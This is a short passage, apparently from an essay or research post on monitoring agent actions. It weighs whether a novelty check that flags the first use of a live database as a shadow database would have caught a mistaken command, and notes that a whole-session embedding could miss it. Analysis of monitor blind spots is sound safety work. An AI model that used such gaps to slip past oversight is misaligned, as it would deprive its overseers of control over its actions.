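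A narrower novelty check might also have caught that mistake. The live database had presumably never served as a shadow database before, so a rule that flags the first use of any database in that role would have stopped the command. An embedding of the whole session could easily miss the change. But a system that checked every such combination of option and value would also flag many harmless first uses, and choosing which combinations to check would again require some idea of which are dangerous.
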